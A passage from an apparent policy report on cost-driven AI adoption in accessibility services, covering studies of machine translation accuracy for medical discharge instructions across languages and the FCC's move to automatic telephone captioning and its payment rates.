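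Visible structures can also work, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on the subject, examines when they might. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite suggests that they can work when organisations are held to goals and timetables. Agreements that set these for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management, while diversity training and networking programmes achieved little. A hospital required to report its error rate in each language would be in a similar position to the employers with hiring goals.

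### What could protect quality

The standard economic reply is that competition protects quality. Hart and colleagues show that if consumers buy directly, can judge quality and can choose among many suppliers, a supplier loses income from every harmful cut and gains from every improvement. In the worked example, the supplier would then choose 16 instead of 100. But they call consumers' ability to judge quality "probably the wrong assumption for health".

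Competition has nevertheless improved a service whose quality is hard to specify. Between 1990 and 2009, about a third of Swedish municipalities opened elderly care to private providers. *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) compared changes in mortality among people aged 70 and over with changes among people in their sixties in the same municipality. It then compared the results with those from municipalities that kept all care in-house. Opening the market reduced mortality in the affected age groups by 1.7%, or about four extra weeks of life for someone entering a nursing home with two years to live. It also cut the cost per resident by 1.7%. Total spending did not fall, which suggests that municipalities used the savings to provide more places.

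The study measured the effect on whole municipalities, so its result includes any improvement in public homes that now faced competition. Knutsson and Tyrefors also suggest that the results may differ because relatives can visit a nursing home and see how the staff treat residents, while nobody chooses an ambulance. Discharge sheets are more like ambulances, because few families choose a hospital for its Somali translations and most could not compare them.

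Reputation might do more to protect quality, because a hospital buys translation repeatedly and can drop a bad vendor. Bergman and colleagues explain that this threat is weaker for public buyers because procurement rules require objective and transparent decisions. These rules often prevent a buyer from rewarding good past work that it cannot document. Awarding contracts to the lowest bidder weakens reputation further, since a vendor's record then has no effect on who wins.

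Better contracts may help protect quality. *Procure Better*, a project at IFN, the Swedish research institute where Knutsson and Tyrefors work, is examining whether stricter requirements and more expert buyers in Stockholm's ambulance tenders can prevent the loss of quality. For translation, a buyer would need to specify accuracy in each language and pay someone to test it. Without testing, a vendor can build a good reputation on the languages that hospital staff can read.

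Professional norms matter. Even the flat-wage result depends on something like them, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and follow the employer's wishes about how to divide their time. Bergman and colleagues also cite work on employees with a sense of mission, who may work harder when they can choose an employer that shares that mission. For example, a translator who cares about patients may spend ten extra minutes on a dosage that nobody will check.

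But norms didn't protect patients in Stockholm, even though the contracts required at least one specialist nurse in each crew. The firms still controlled working hours and training. Norms also depend on people, so a hospital that replaces its translators with software loses the staff most likely to object to a bad translation.

For AI, the most important reply is that technology can cut costs and improve quality at the same time. The worked example assumed that cuts hurt users. If a hospital previously sent families home with English-only sheets, a reasonably accurate machine translation would help them, so *b(e)* would be negative, say −4√*e*. The institution still chooses 100, but users now gain 40 instead of losing 120. The efficient level is 144, so the institution adopts too little AI.

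The size of *b(e)* also depends on the language, as the Seattle results for Spanish and Somali showed. As models improve, more languages should resemble Spanish. But the institution's own condition, *c′(e)* = 1, doesn't include the loss of quality, so the institution makes the same choice in both languages. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether AI will make services better or worse, only that an institution that cares only about cost will adopt the tool either way and have no reason to find out which happened.

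### Six predictions

The theories lead to six predictions for cases where institutions adopt AI mainly as the cheapest way to meet a legal duty and nobody outside regularly tests the quality of the service.

1. Adoption follows cost. Institutions will introduce AI first where it saves the most money, even if tests show that it works better elsewhere. A hospital that used machine translation for Spanish but kept its Somali translators because of their lower error rate would be a counterexample.

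2. Measured features hold up while unmeasured ones fall. Translations will arrive faster and in more languages, but more of them will leave out a warning or change its meaning. The Stockholm ambulances followed this pattern, with faster responses and more deaths.

3. Errors concentrate on the people least able to complain. Machine translation tends to be worse in languages with little training text whatever the institution's motives, so uneven error rates alone would not confirm this. It would be more telling if institutions fixed known errors quickly for groups with lawyers, advocates or bilingual staff on their side, and slowly for everyone else.

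4. Human review thins over time. A manager can see how many minutes a reviewer spends on each sheet but rarely sees the harm that the reviewer prevented. After several months without complaints, the checking may look like waste. This follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measurement, but the studies of cleaning, ambulances and elderly care did not test it directly.

5. Vendors come to define compliance. Most institutions cannot evaluate these tools themselves, so they may rely on the vendor's certificate, and regulators may gradually accept it too. In Edelman's research, employers and their lawyers had this influence. The overlay company accessiBe made a bid for it by advertising that its product could make any website comply with WCAG.

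6. Human provision shrinks afterwards. Most of the savings appear only when an institution spends less on people. Once the translators have left, it is expensive to bring them back, and fewer staff remain who would notice mistakes. Those studies did not test this prediction either, and Swedish elderly care gives a reason for caution, because lower costs there seem to have paid for more places. A hospital could likewise spend its savings on human translators for the documents where mistakes are most dangerous.

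## How accurate is AI translation of written medical instructions?

AI now translates medical instructions into Spanish about as accurately as professional translators do. It has done much worse with Somali and Armenian in blinded tests on real discharge instructions. Those tests used older systems, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but nobody appears to have repeated the tests with them.

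### The Seattle results in full

Martos and colleagues tested 34 of the sheets that Seattle Children's Hospital gave to families between May 2023 and May 2024. These 34 ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. The blinded graders saw the English beside one translation at a time, in sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. The same grader scored both translations of a section, but not consecutively.

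Graders marked each section from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (accuracy and completeness), meaning, and severity of errors. A severity mark of 3 or lower counted as a clinically impactful error. When a grader was unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians decided. The table shows the share of sections, and of whole sheets, with at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
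|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The whole-sheet figures are higher because one bad section makes the whole sheet count as bad, and the average sheet had between four and five sections. Besides the feeding tube that became a "test tube", the graded errors included a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery that was translated as a warning about changes in poetry. Another sheet told parents to call the cardiologist if their child was limping after a catheter procedure, but the word for limping was unintelligible.

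Professional translators also made serious errors, and more than half of their Chinese sheets contained at least one. Some of this may reflect strict grading. Because different people graded each language, it is safer to compare AI and professional translations within a language than to compare languages with each other. The share of sections with clinically impactful errors was higher with AI by 27 percentage points in Vietnamese, 32 in Chinese and 79 in Somali. Some graders may also have recognized the AI translations by their clumsy wording, which could have lowered their marks.

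Martos and colleagues also tested whether the AI was non-inferior, meaning worse by less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale, a margin they chose with the hospital's language staff. Because a small average difference could be luck, the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of differences that the data reasonably allow) had to stay below 0.2. In Spanish, the AI passed on adequacy, where it scored 0.08 points lower than professionals (interval −0.02 to 0.19), and on severity of errors. It failed on meaning, where it was also 0.08 points lower but the interval reached 0.20, and on fluency, where it was 0.38 points lower. It failed on all four measures in the other three languages, and in Somali it trailed by 1.7 to 2.1 points.

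The Spanish result is good, but it falls slightly short of showing that the AI was as good as a human. The AI and the professionals each had 10 faulty Spanish sections, but the AI's were spread over eight sheets and the professionals' over four. With only 34 sheets, that difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

### Tests of large language models

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, tested a large language model, the kind of system that Seattle Children's had chosen not to use. They had the November 2024 version of GPT-4o translate 20 instructions into six languages. Doctors at a children's hospital had written the instructions as free text, averaging 75 words each. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations without knowing their source.

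GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional ones. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o's version 5% of the time in Armenian and 14% in Somali, so switching to a language model at the end of 2024 would not have solved the Somali problem. GPT-4o's Arabic and Chinese translations also generally scored lower than the professional versions, but it matched the professionals in Spanish and Bengali. When a linguist corrected GPT-4o's drafts, their overall quality was at least similar to that of professional translations in all six languages.

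Three studies published in 2026 also tested models from 2024. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short instruction sheets written by emergency doctors. The sheets covered abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. The tools translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and one hospital translator per language graded the results. Average scores were close, at 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate, but in Albanian ChatGPT-4 scored clearly higher than Google Translate. The translators found potentially harmful errors in Copilot's and Google Translate's Albanian and Portuguese translations, and none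 in ChatGPT-4's translations into any language.

But each tool produced only 12 translations. A tool that makes a harmful error in 22% of its translations would still produce 12 without one about 5% of the time, so the absence of harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations is weak evidence of safety. The study also had no professional translations for comparison.

The evidence for Spanish is stronger. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 randomly chosen free-text instructions that a Boston emergency department issued in the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations average marks between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer marked down a single translation for its word for "concussion", which was one of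 several correct terms. With no unacceptable translations in 100, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. But the team had refined its prompt on earlier batches of instructions from the same department, which a busy doctor pasting text into a chatbot would not have done.

In the Australian study *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and three ordinary translation tools translated two invented palliative care documents into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. One was a plain summary for a patient with dementia, and the other was a technical letter between clinicians about a patient with leukaemia. Only software scored the translations, measuring how closely their wording matched a professional translation on a scale from 0 to 1. On the most commonly used measure, GPT-4o's Chinese score fell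 from 0.43 for the summary to 0.27 for the letter, while its Vietnamese score fell only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.69.

Such scores penalise a correct translation for using different words, and they don't measure whether an error would hurt anyone. The professional Arabic translation began as an AI draft, so the Arabic scores may partly measure how much one machine's wording resembles another's.

### Has the gap between languages narrowed?

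AI translation of written medical instructions is probably accurate, but the best evidence comes from leaflets and general text. The newest leading models in a published medical comparison date from late 2025. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on translating 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages. The same model then translated each result back into English without access to the original, and software scored how similar the two English texts were in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. Tagalog (0.950) and Haitian Creole (0.955), which have little text online, scored about the same as Spanish (0.954) and Vietnamese (0.953). The difference between the two languages with the least text and the four with the most was not statistically significant.

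*Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024) reported potentially clinically significant errors in 33.3% of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole translations and 23.3% of Google Translate's, compared with 8.3% of professional ones.

The two studies measured different things, though, and there are good reasons to distrust the newer measure. When Anyaegbuna and colleagues had the models translate professional translations back into English, the professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94, slightly below the AI average of 0.95. The models are unlikely to have been better than the professionals. A stiff, literal translation probably matches the original English more closely when translated back than a natural one does. The researchers warn that the score could miss a wrong dose, or "do not take" becoming "take". The leaflets were also polished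 public documents, which the models may have seen during training. On a separate measure of closeness to the professional translations, Tagalog and Haitian Creole still did worse than the four languages with the most text.

*Labadain-MedQA* (de Jesus and Nunes, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical translation into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste with very little text online. Two health professionals who are native Tetun speakers rated translations of 100 short medical texts for accuracy and fluency, without knowing which were human. The model averaged 4.02 out of 5 and the human translator 4.43, a statistically significant difference, though 4.02 is a high score for so small a language. The researchers had helped the model by giving it ten sample translations and a second pass to correct its spelling. The texts were flashcards and general patient information rather than instructions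 for a particular child.

General translation tests include newer models. On the hard items in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored between 0.74 and 0.93 in a group of second-tier languages, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model was better overall, and its scores had a narrower range. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, describes an older test covering 55 languages as mostly "solved" by the best systems, but warns that some widely used automatic scores no longer agree well with human judgement.

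A hospital that adopts AI to save money may not buy the best model, and the choice matters more in some languages than in others. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested models' answers to clinical questions, not their translations, in English and in Hausa, a major West African language. A leading model's average score for correctness fell from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa. The average for five smaller models that a clinic could run on its own computers fell from 1.57 to −0.03, and a score below zero meant that the answers were harmful on average. A manager who tried one of the smaller models only in English would have had little warning of how badly it might do in Hausa.

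The gap for Somali discharge sheets will remain uncertain until somebody tests current models the way Martos and colleagues tested Azure's. This should not be expensive, because the same 34 sheets total roughly 10,000 words and a hospital that already has professional translations would mainly need to pay for grading.

### Why some languages fare worse

When a language has few translated examples, a model's training data includes common words often enough but may lack a medical term or an unusual phrase. The model still has to produce a translation, so it may use a more familiar word that is wrong. Translating "nasogastric tube" as "test tube" looks like this kind of mistake.

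The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared GPT-4o's performance in 14 African languages with the amount of web text available in each. GPT-4o performed best in Swahili, less well in languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Zulu and Hausa, and worst in languages with little, such as Wolof. Translating into these languages, as discharge instructions always require, was harder for the models than tasks such as sorting texts by topic, because it involves writing the language as well as understanding it.

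Better data can make up for some of this. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) describes small models trained on carefully selected translations in 19 African languages. These models have only 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but they scored higher on automatic measures than general models with 27 billion or more.

The amount of web text in a language doesn't fully explain how accurate its translations are. Anyaegbuna and colleagues place Chinese and Vietnamese in the group with the most web text, yet in Seattle about half the Chinese sections and two-fifths of the Vietnamese ones had clinically impactful errors. Martos and colleagues point to differences between the languages. English and Spanish have similar sentence structures and share much medical vocabulary, whereas translating into Chinese often requires rearranging the sentence, which leaves more room for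 mistakes.

GPT-4o did as well as professionals in Bengali, though researchers have long counted it among the languages with too little digital text. Armenian has stayed near the bottom for years. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), Google Translate kept the meaning of 20 common emergency phrases in 94% of cases in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. A hospital therefore can't safely infer how a tool will perform in one language from its results in another, or from how many people speak the language.

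### Why the kind of text matters

Hospitals write discharge instructions mainly as templates, standard text that staff reuse for every patient with the same condition, or as free text, which a doctor types for a particular patient. Doctors often type free text in a hurry, and it may contain typing errors, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. A translation model can mistranslate any of these.

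Long sentences also cause errors. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (2016), "Stop smoking" received full marks in both Spanish and Chinese, but errors became more likely as the English became harder to read, especially in Chinese. The same problem may explain more recent findings of lower accuracy in Russian, which has plenty of training text. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) gives the Russian figures as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate, and attributes the lower accuracy to the doctors' convoluted sentences and odd word choices.

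Per-sentence accuracy can make a translation seem more reliable than it is. If 90% of sentences are accurate and errors are independent, a six-sentence sheet has a 47% chance of containing at least one inaccurate sentence. Many of these errors would be harmless, but according to the review, up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

Difficult text and a difficult language seem to compound each other. Claude Sonnet 3.5 handled real free text in Spanish almost perfectly. In Seattle, 27 of the 34 sheets consisted entirely of template text, but nearly all the Somali translations were still faulty.

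Templates offer a way round the problem, because a hospital can have each one professionally translated once and reuse it. A typical template would cost about $48 per language to translate, however many families received it. Translated templates would have covered about four-fifths of the Seattle sheets, leaving the rest for machine translation, which needs checking.

### Why fluent errors are hard to see

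Translation models learn both which words match the English and what a normal sentence in the other language looks like. For most languages, far more text is available for learning normal sentences than for learning which words match. A model can therefore write a fluent sentence that gets the meaning wrong, and readers cannot tell from the fluency whether the translation is right.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of errors in machine-translated exam questions, including two that did not make the sentences look wrong. One question described a 14-year-old boy who was embarrassed by his breast growth. The French version later used the feminine word for "patient", which could change the likely diagnosis from a male hormonal condition to normal female development. In a Danish translation of a legal question, a 200-acre plot became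 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as large.

The nurse who hands over a discharge sheet can usually read only the English, and the parent only the translation, so neither can compare the two.

The Seattle model's Somali scored only 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.8 for the professional translation. Many parents would have noticed something was wrong and perhaps called the hospital. Newer language models generally write more naturally. If their errors are fewer but harder to notice, total harm may still fall, though parents are more likely to trust each remaining error.

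A manager who speaks only English might check a tool by having it translate its output back into English. This catches some gross errors, but the second translation can also hide a mistake, for instance by turning an odd phrase into the English one that normally appears in that context. Anyaegbuna and colleagues repeated their test with a different model doing the back-translation and got almost identical scores, so the results were not simply due to a model translating its own wording. The test still did not show whether a Haitian parent would have understood the page.

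### From accuracy to patients' health

None of these studies measured what happened to patients. The graders predicted which errors would affect care, and they could have overestimated or underestimated the harm. A serious error may do no harm if the family already heard the correct instructions from an interpreter. Graders may also rate an error as minor when it would confuse a frightened parent.

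Patients may not understand even an accurate translation. The English instructions that Brewster and colleagues used were written at about the reading level of the last years of American high school, and a faithful translation would be about as difficult. Kokorelias and colleagues recommend asking patients to repeat the instructions in their own words, which tests understanding directly and can reveal a bad translation or a confusing original.

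A study of outcomes would give similar families different versions of the sheet and count dosing mistakes, missed appointments and return visits to the hospital. It would need a group that received the usual service, which for many families is a sheet in English. Anyaegbuna and colleagues report the results most favourable to AI in less common languages, but they write that their data "cannot support relaxing human review requirements" for critical documents until researchers have studied patients' understanding and health.

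## What happens when live interpreting and captioning are automated?

Nobody can check live interpreting or captions before they reach the user. Institutions began trying to save money on this work before AI could do any of it. In the earliest example, a qualified person still did the work, but remotely.

### Interpreters on a screen

In the 2000s, American hospitals began replacing some on-site sign language interpreters with video remote interpreting. Staff wheel a screen to the bedside, and an interpreter in a call centre uses it to sign to the patient and speak to the doctor. Video interpreters usually bill by the minute and appear quickly, whereas an on-site interpreter may take hours to arrive. A deaf patient who reaches a rural emergency department at night may have no other way to get a qualified interpreter.

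Video interpreting also brought new problems. If the picture freezes for a second, the patient loses whole signs, because the hands, face and movement all carry meaning. Staff may not know how to set up the equipment. A patient who is lying flat, in labour or attached to a drip may be unable to see the screen or sign to the camera. Poorna Kushalnagar and colleagues surveyed deaf Americans who sign and reported in 2019 that only 41% of the 555 who had used video interpreting in health care were satisfied with its quality. That figure doesn't account for the alternative, which for some may have been a relative or a pen and paper.

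Deaf patients sued Laurel Regional Hospital in Maryland partly over its video interpreting, and a 2006 settlement with them and the Justice Department set conditions for using it. The department put similar conditions into its ADA rules in 2010, after hospitals had been using the equipment for years. The picture must be free of lags and blurring, and large enough to show the interpreter's face, arms, hands and fingers whatever position the patient is in. The sound must be clear, and the hospital must train its staff to start the system quickly.

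A later case, *Silva v. Baptist Health South Florida*, dealt with what a patient has to prove. Two deaf patients said that the hospitals' video interpreting had repeatedly failed. The trial judge ruled against them, partly because they could not show that poor communication had harmed their treatment. In 2017 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that the question was whether the patients had an equal opportunity to exchange medical information. It also recognised how hard it is for a deaf patient to recount a conversation she could not hear. The court did not settle whether the hospitals were liable, but its reasoning would help anyone who complains about a bad AI interpreter, who would have the same difficulty.

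### Captioned telephone calls

Automation has gone much further in captioned telephone calls. The main US service is for people who can speak but have trouble hearing on the phone. They listen to the other person and read captions of what they say at the same time. The telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), pays captioning companies by the minute from a national fund that telephone companies contribute to.

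The law governing relay services has two requirements that can conflict. Relay calls must be functionally equivalent to ordinary calls, but the FCC must also make them available "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner", which encourages the agency to look for the cheapest method.

Until 2020 a human "communications assistant" took part in every captioned call, usually by repeating the other person's words into speech recognition software. The software already produced most of the text, and the assistant supplied clear speech in a voice it could recognize well. In 2018 the FCC ruled that companies could leave the assistant out and use the software to transcribe the other person's speech directly.

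TDI, an American organisation that campaigns for deaf people's access to communications, has objected to that decision ever since. TDI's *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024), filed jointly with the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America, argued that the FCC had skipped the usual public consultation and relied on a single flawed study. In a meeting described in TDI (2020), the organisation had also warned the FCC that many existing minimum standards assumed a human assistant and did not fully address quality, privacy or emergency calls on automatic services.

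In 2020, MachineGenius became the first company to win approval for fully automatic captions. According to Next TV's *FCC (Conditionally) OKs First Automatic IP Captioning*, the FCC's comparative tests found that its captions had "significantly" lower average error rates and shorter average delays than those produced by human assistants.

### One price for two services

From July 2021, the FCC paid $1.30 a minute for captions, whether people or software produced them. About 15% of minutes were fully automatic at the time. That share averaged 43.5% in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023, and reached 85% in December 2023, according to the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024). Companies expected it to average 84.5% in 2024.

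The companies had a strong financial reason to switch to automatic captions. In 2023 automatic captions cost them about $0.60 a minute and human-assisted captions $1.04, so they earned $0.70 above cost on each automatic minute and $0.26 on each human-assisted minute. A company captioning a million minutes a month could gain $440,000 a month by switching all of them from human-assisted to automatic captions. For 2024 the companies projected that human-assisted captions would cost $1.32 a minute, more than the FCC was paying.

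Money was only one reason for the shift to automatic captions. Speech recognition improved over these years, and the FCC found that users increasingly picked automatic captions when they had a choice. But it found that human assistants handled a substantially larger share of minutes at companies that let users choose than at companies that chose for them. Some of this difference could exist because users who want a human seek out companies that offer one. Even so, the difference suggests that companies moved some calls to software that users would have left with a person.

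The FCC concluded that a single rate encouraged companies to push automatic captions "regardless of whether the quality is better or worse". In July 2024 it adopted separate rates, with a gap that widens over time. Under the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025), companies received $1.05 a minute for automatic captions and $1.40 for human-assisted ones in 2025–26. Under the next order, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), the rates for 2026–27 are $0.95 and $1.45.

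The table compares the gap between the two rates with the gap between the two costs. The last two columns show how much more a company earns above cost from an automatic minute than from a human-assisted one.

| Period | Automatic rate | Human-assisted rate | Extra from automating, at 2023 costs | Extra from automating, at projected 2024 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate, from July 2021 | $1.30 | $1.30 | $0.44 | $0.67 |
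| First year of separate rates | $1.17 | $1.35 | $0.26 | $0.49 |
| 2025–26 | $1.05 | $1.40 | $0.09 | $0.32 |
| 2026–27 | $0.95 | $1.45 | −$0.06 | $0.17 |

Whether companies still gain by automating therefore depends on which cost figures are closer to today's. A supplement of $0.23 a minute, for assistants who earn at least $18.38 an hour, would make human-assisted minutes more profitable than automatic ones under either set of costs. Both sets are two or three years old, though, and automatic captions have probably become cheaper to produce since.

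Paying more for human help creates the opposite temptation. The FCC worried that companies might hire barely trained assistants to work from home and add them to calls just to collect the higher rate. It therefore pays that rate only for time when an assistant works on a single call and actively produces or corrects the captions, rather than just monitoring them.

### What the accuracy tests measure

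The usual test of captions is the word error rate. A tester compares the captions with a correct transcript and counts the words that the captions got wrong (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). Dividing by the number of words in the transcript (*N*) gives the rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Automatic captions do well on this test. In *Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2022), the FCC reported evidence, including tests by a federally funded research centre, that automatic captions started sooner after a call began, appeared with less delay, and were generally about as accurate as human-assisted captions and often more accurate. The FCC was more confident by January 2026, when it wrote in a notice, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), that automatic captions "frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human captioning"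 while being faster and cheaper.

The companies' own figures are less favorable. Nagish, which uses only speech recognition, reported average accuracy of 95% in laboratory tests. ClearCaptions, which uses both methods, reported that 89% of the automatic calls it evaluated in June 2021 were at least 95% accurate. At 95% accuracy, captions for someone speaking 150 words a minute contain seven or eight wrong words a minute. Most of these errors will be harmless, and the user may hear enough to work out what was said. The figures are also old for a technology improving so quickly.

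TDI objects to any use of averages, pointing out that a ship can run aground in a sea with an average depth of a mile. It argues that what matters to a user is who gets the errors and when. Speech recognition is trained mostly on standard American English, so it does worse with regional and ethnic dialects, foreign accents and speech affected by illness. Background noise causes more errors, and TDI argues that people whose speech the software handles badly are also more likely to live and work in noisy places. ClearCaptions, which opposed TDI's proposals, agreed that the software could fail on calls with dialects, accents, noise or unusual speech, and that these calls should go to a person.

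The software transcribes the person on the other end of the call, so someone with hearing loss can't get better captions by speaking clearly herself. If a stroke has affected her sister's speech, or her doctor has a foreign accent and is calling from a noisy ward, her captions could be far worse than average, even if her neighbour's are excellent.

The word error rate also treats every word alike. Changing "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty milligrams" counts as one error, and so does changing "the" to "a". *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) found only a weak correlation between four common accuracy measures, including some designed to improve on the word error rate, and the ratings that deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers gave to captioned clips. Television viewers don't have to reply to what they read, so the result may not carry over exactly to telephone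 calls, but it gives little reason to think that a good accuracy score guarantees captions that work for the user.

### Quality standards that never arrived

In 2018, the FCC asked for ideas about quality measures for captioned calls in the same document that approved automatic captions. Two years later it drafted a rule, published as *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), that would have added accuracy and delay to the minimum standards, but it did not adopt the rule. In February 2023, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, brought together captioning companies, researchers and deaf organisations to work out how to measure quality.

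Their report, MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), stated that after twenty years of captioned calls in the United States, companies faced no standards for accuracy, delay or overall effectiveness. The group agreed unanimously that by any measure, the quality needed for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today". It advised the FCC to distinguish what was feasible now from what the law required, and to keep closing the gap.

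MITRE's group had good reasons for not naming a number. People and software make different kinds of mistakes, and a measure has to be fair to both. Someone who hears fairly well needs less from captions than someone who hears almost nothing. If the software shows a wrong word and then replaces it, a tester has to decide which version counts and when to stop timing the delay. A measure based on how serious each error is would be more useful, but judges might score the same captions differently. Most of the group supported using the word error rate until somebody devised a better measure, along with tests of delay and surveys on punctuation and non-speech sounds.

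Some companies asked the FCC to settle questions about quality before it changed the rates. The FCC refused, saying it did not need a quality measure to see that $1.30 was too much to pay for something that cost $0.60. It added that keeping the single rate would push companies away from human assistants. Both points are sound. Its earlier decision was weaker, because it set one price for two different services without a way to tell which served users better, and then kept that price for three years. Most of the human captioning was gone by the time the rates changed.

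It is unclear whether that change helped users overall. Captions almost certainly became faster, and average accuracy may well have improved. But the FCC thought that human assistants might make captions more accurate on "a substantial portion of calls", and no regular public measurement shows what happened on those calls. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) still described the FCC as "engaged in developing" numerical standards for captioned calls.

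### The right to switch to a person

In May 2024 TDI and its partners petitioned the FCC to require every captioning company to offer a human assistant, at the start of a call or at any point during it. They also asked the FCC to stop approving automatic-only companies until it had made that rule. The FCC had been answering such worries by saying that users could choose. In a letter to Senator Jerry Moran about the first approvals, it pointed out that nobody had to use automatic captions and that other companies still offered assistants.

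TDI replied that a user cannot change companies in the middle of a call. Some users cannot choose a company beforehand either, because prisons and emergency shelters can register a shared captioning device and pick the company for everyone who uses it. A prisoner's call to a lawyer could therefore depend entirely on software that the prison selected.

The captioning companies disagreed about letting users switch between automatic and human captioning. CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and the related companies Ultratec and CapTel supported it. All of them already had human assistants, and the rule would also have burdened rivals that offered only automatic captions. Nagish objected to the cost of building a call centre, although CaptionCall said it was willing to work out how to supply human captioning wholesale to companies without their own. ClearCaptions already used an AI system to decide when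 to bring in a person, and argued that users, especially older ones, might find the choice confusing or choose badly.

TDI called that suggestion offensive and said users were best placed to know when captions had failed, since they were the ones reading them. Users can tell when captions turn to nonsense, but they have no reason to press a button when a mistake is plausible, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". ClearCaptions' automatic switching might catch some of those errors, for example when the software gives a word a low confidence score, but it leaves the decision to a company that earns more from one method than the other. Users could have both the button and automatic switching.

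A switch would also produce evidence of where the software fails. Whenever a user asked for a person, the company would learn something about the voice, accent or noise that caused the problem, and the FCC could use this evidence to compare companies. TDI expected most users to stay with automatic captions most of the time, and the share of fully automatic calls to keep growing as the technology improved. It argued for keeping a human available for the remaining calls.

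The FCC now faces the same question with IP Relay, a related service that reads a user's typed words aloud to the other person and turns the spoken reply into text. In late 2024 it approved two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to do this without human assistants. The FCC named T-Mobile as the company offering human-assisted IP Relay, and asked whether it should act to ensure that the human version "does not disappear entirely". Yet it pays the same rate for both versions, $2.2710 a minute in 2026–27. If automation is much cheaper here too, the single rate will give companies a financial reason to drop human assistants, as it did with captions.

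Errors matter more in IP Relay than in captioned calls because most IP Relay users have only the text, while most people who use captioned calls can hear some of the conversation. In its March notice in the Federal Register, the FCC asked whether IP Relay should have a stricter accuracy standard for this reason, and whether the agency should withhold payment from companies that don't meet the standard. Those would be the first rules in this field to tie payment to measured quality.

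### AI interpreters in clinics

A patient who speaks another language is in a position closer to the IP Relay user's. If a Somali-speaking mother and an English-speaking doctor talk through an AI interpreter, neither can check whether the software is interpreting accurately, though the mother can hear whether the doctor sounds worried.

Some start-ups sell AI interpreting, including No Barrier, which makes a tool for medical visits. General translation apps on a phone can do much the same job, and staff can use them without anyone buying anything. Monash Health, a public health service in Melbourne, has trialled AI interpreting. Hospitals have reason to be cautious about vendors' accuracy claims, because vendors can choose the language, script and recording conditions for their own tests.

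An AI interpreter has to recognise and translate speech, but it also has to identify the language being spoken and detect when the speaker has finished. Even a system that translates speech directly into speech has to determine when to start talking.

That decision is hard because people often pause before they have finished. Suppose the doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers, "No, I don't get any," then pauses and adds, "unless I climb the stairs." If the software treats the pause as the end of the answer, the doctor hears a clear "no" and may already be on the next question when the rest arrives. Waiting longer avoids this but leaves an awkward silence after every sentence. Some languages also put the verb at the end, so a system that starts speaking before the verb arrives has to guess it.

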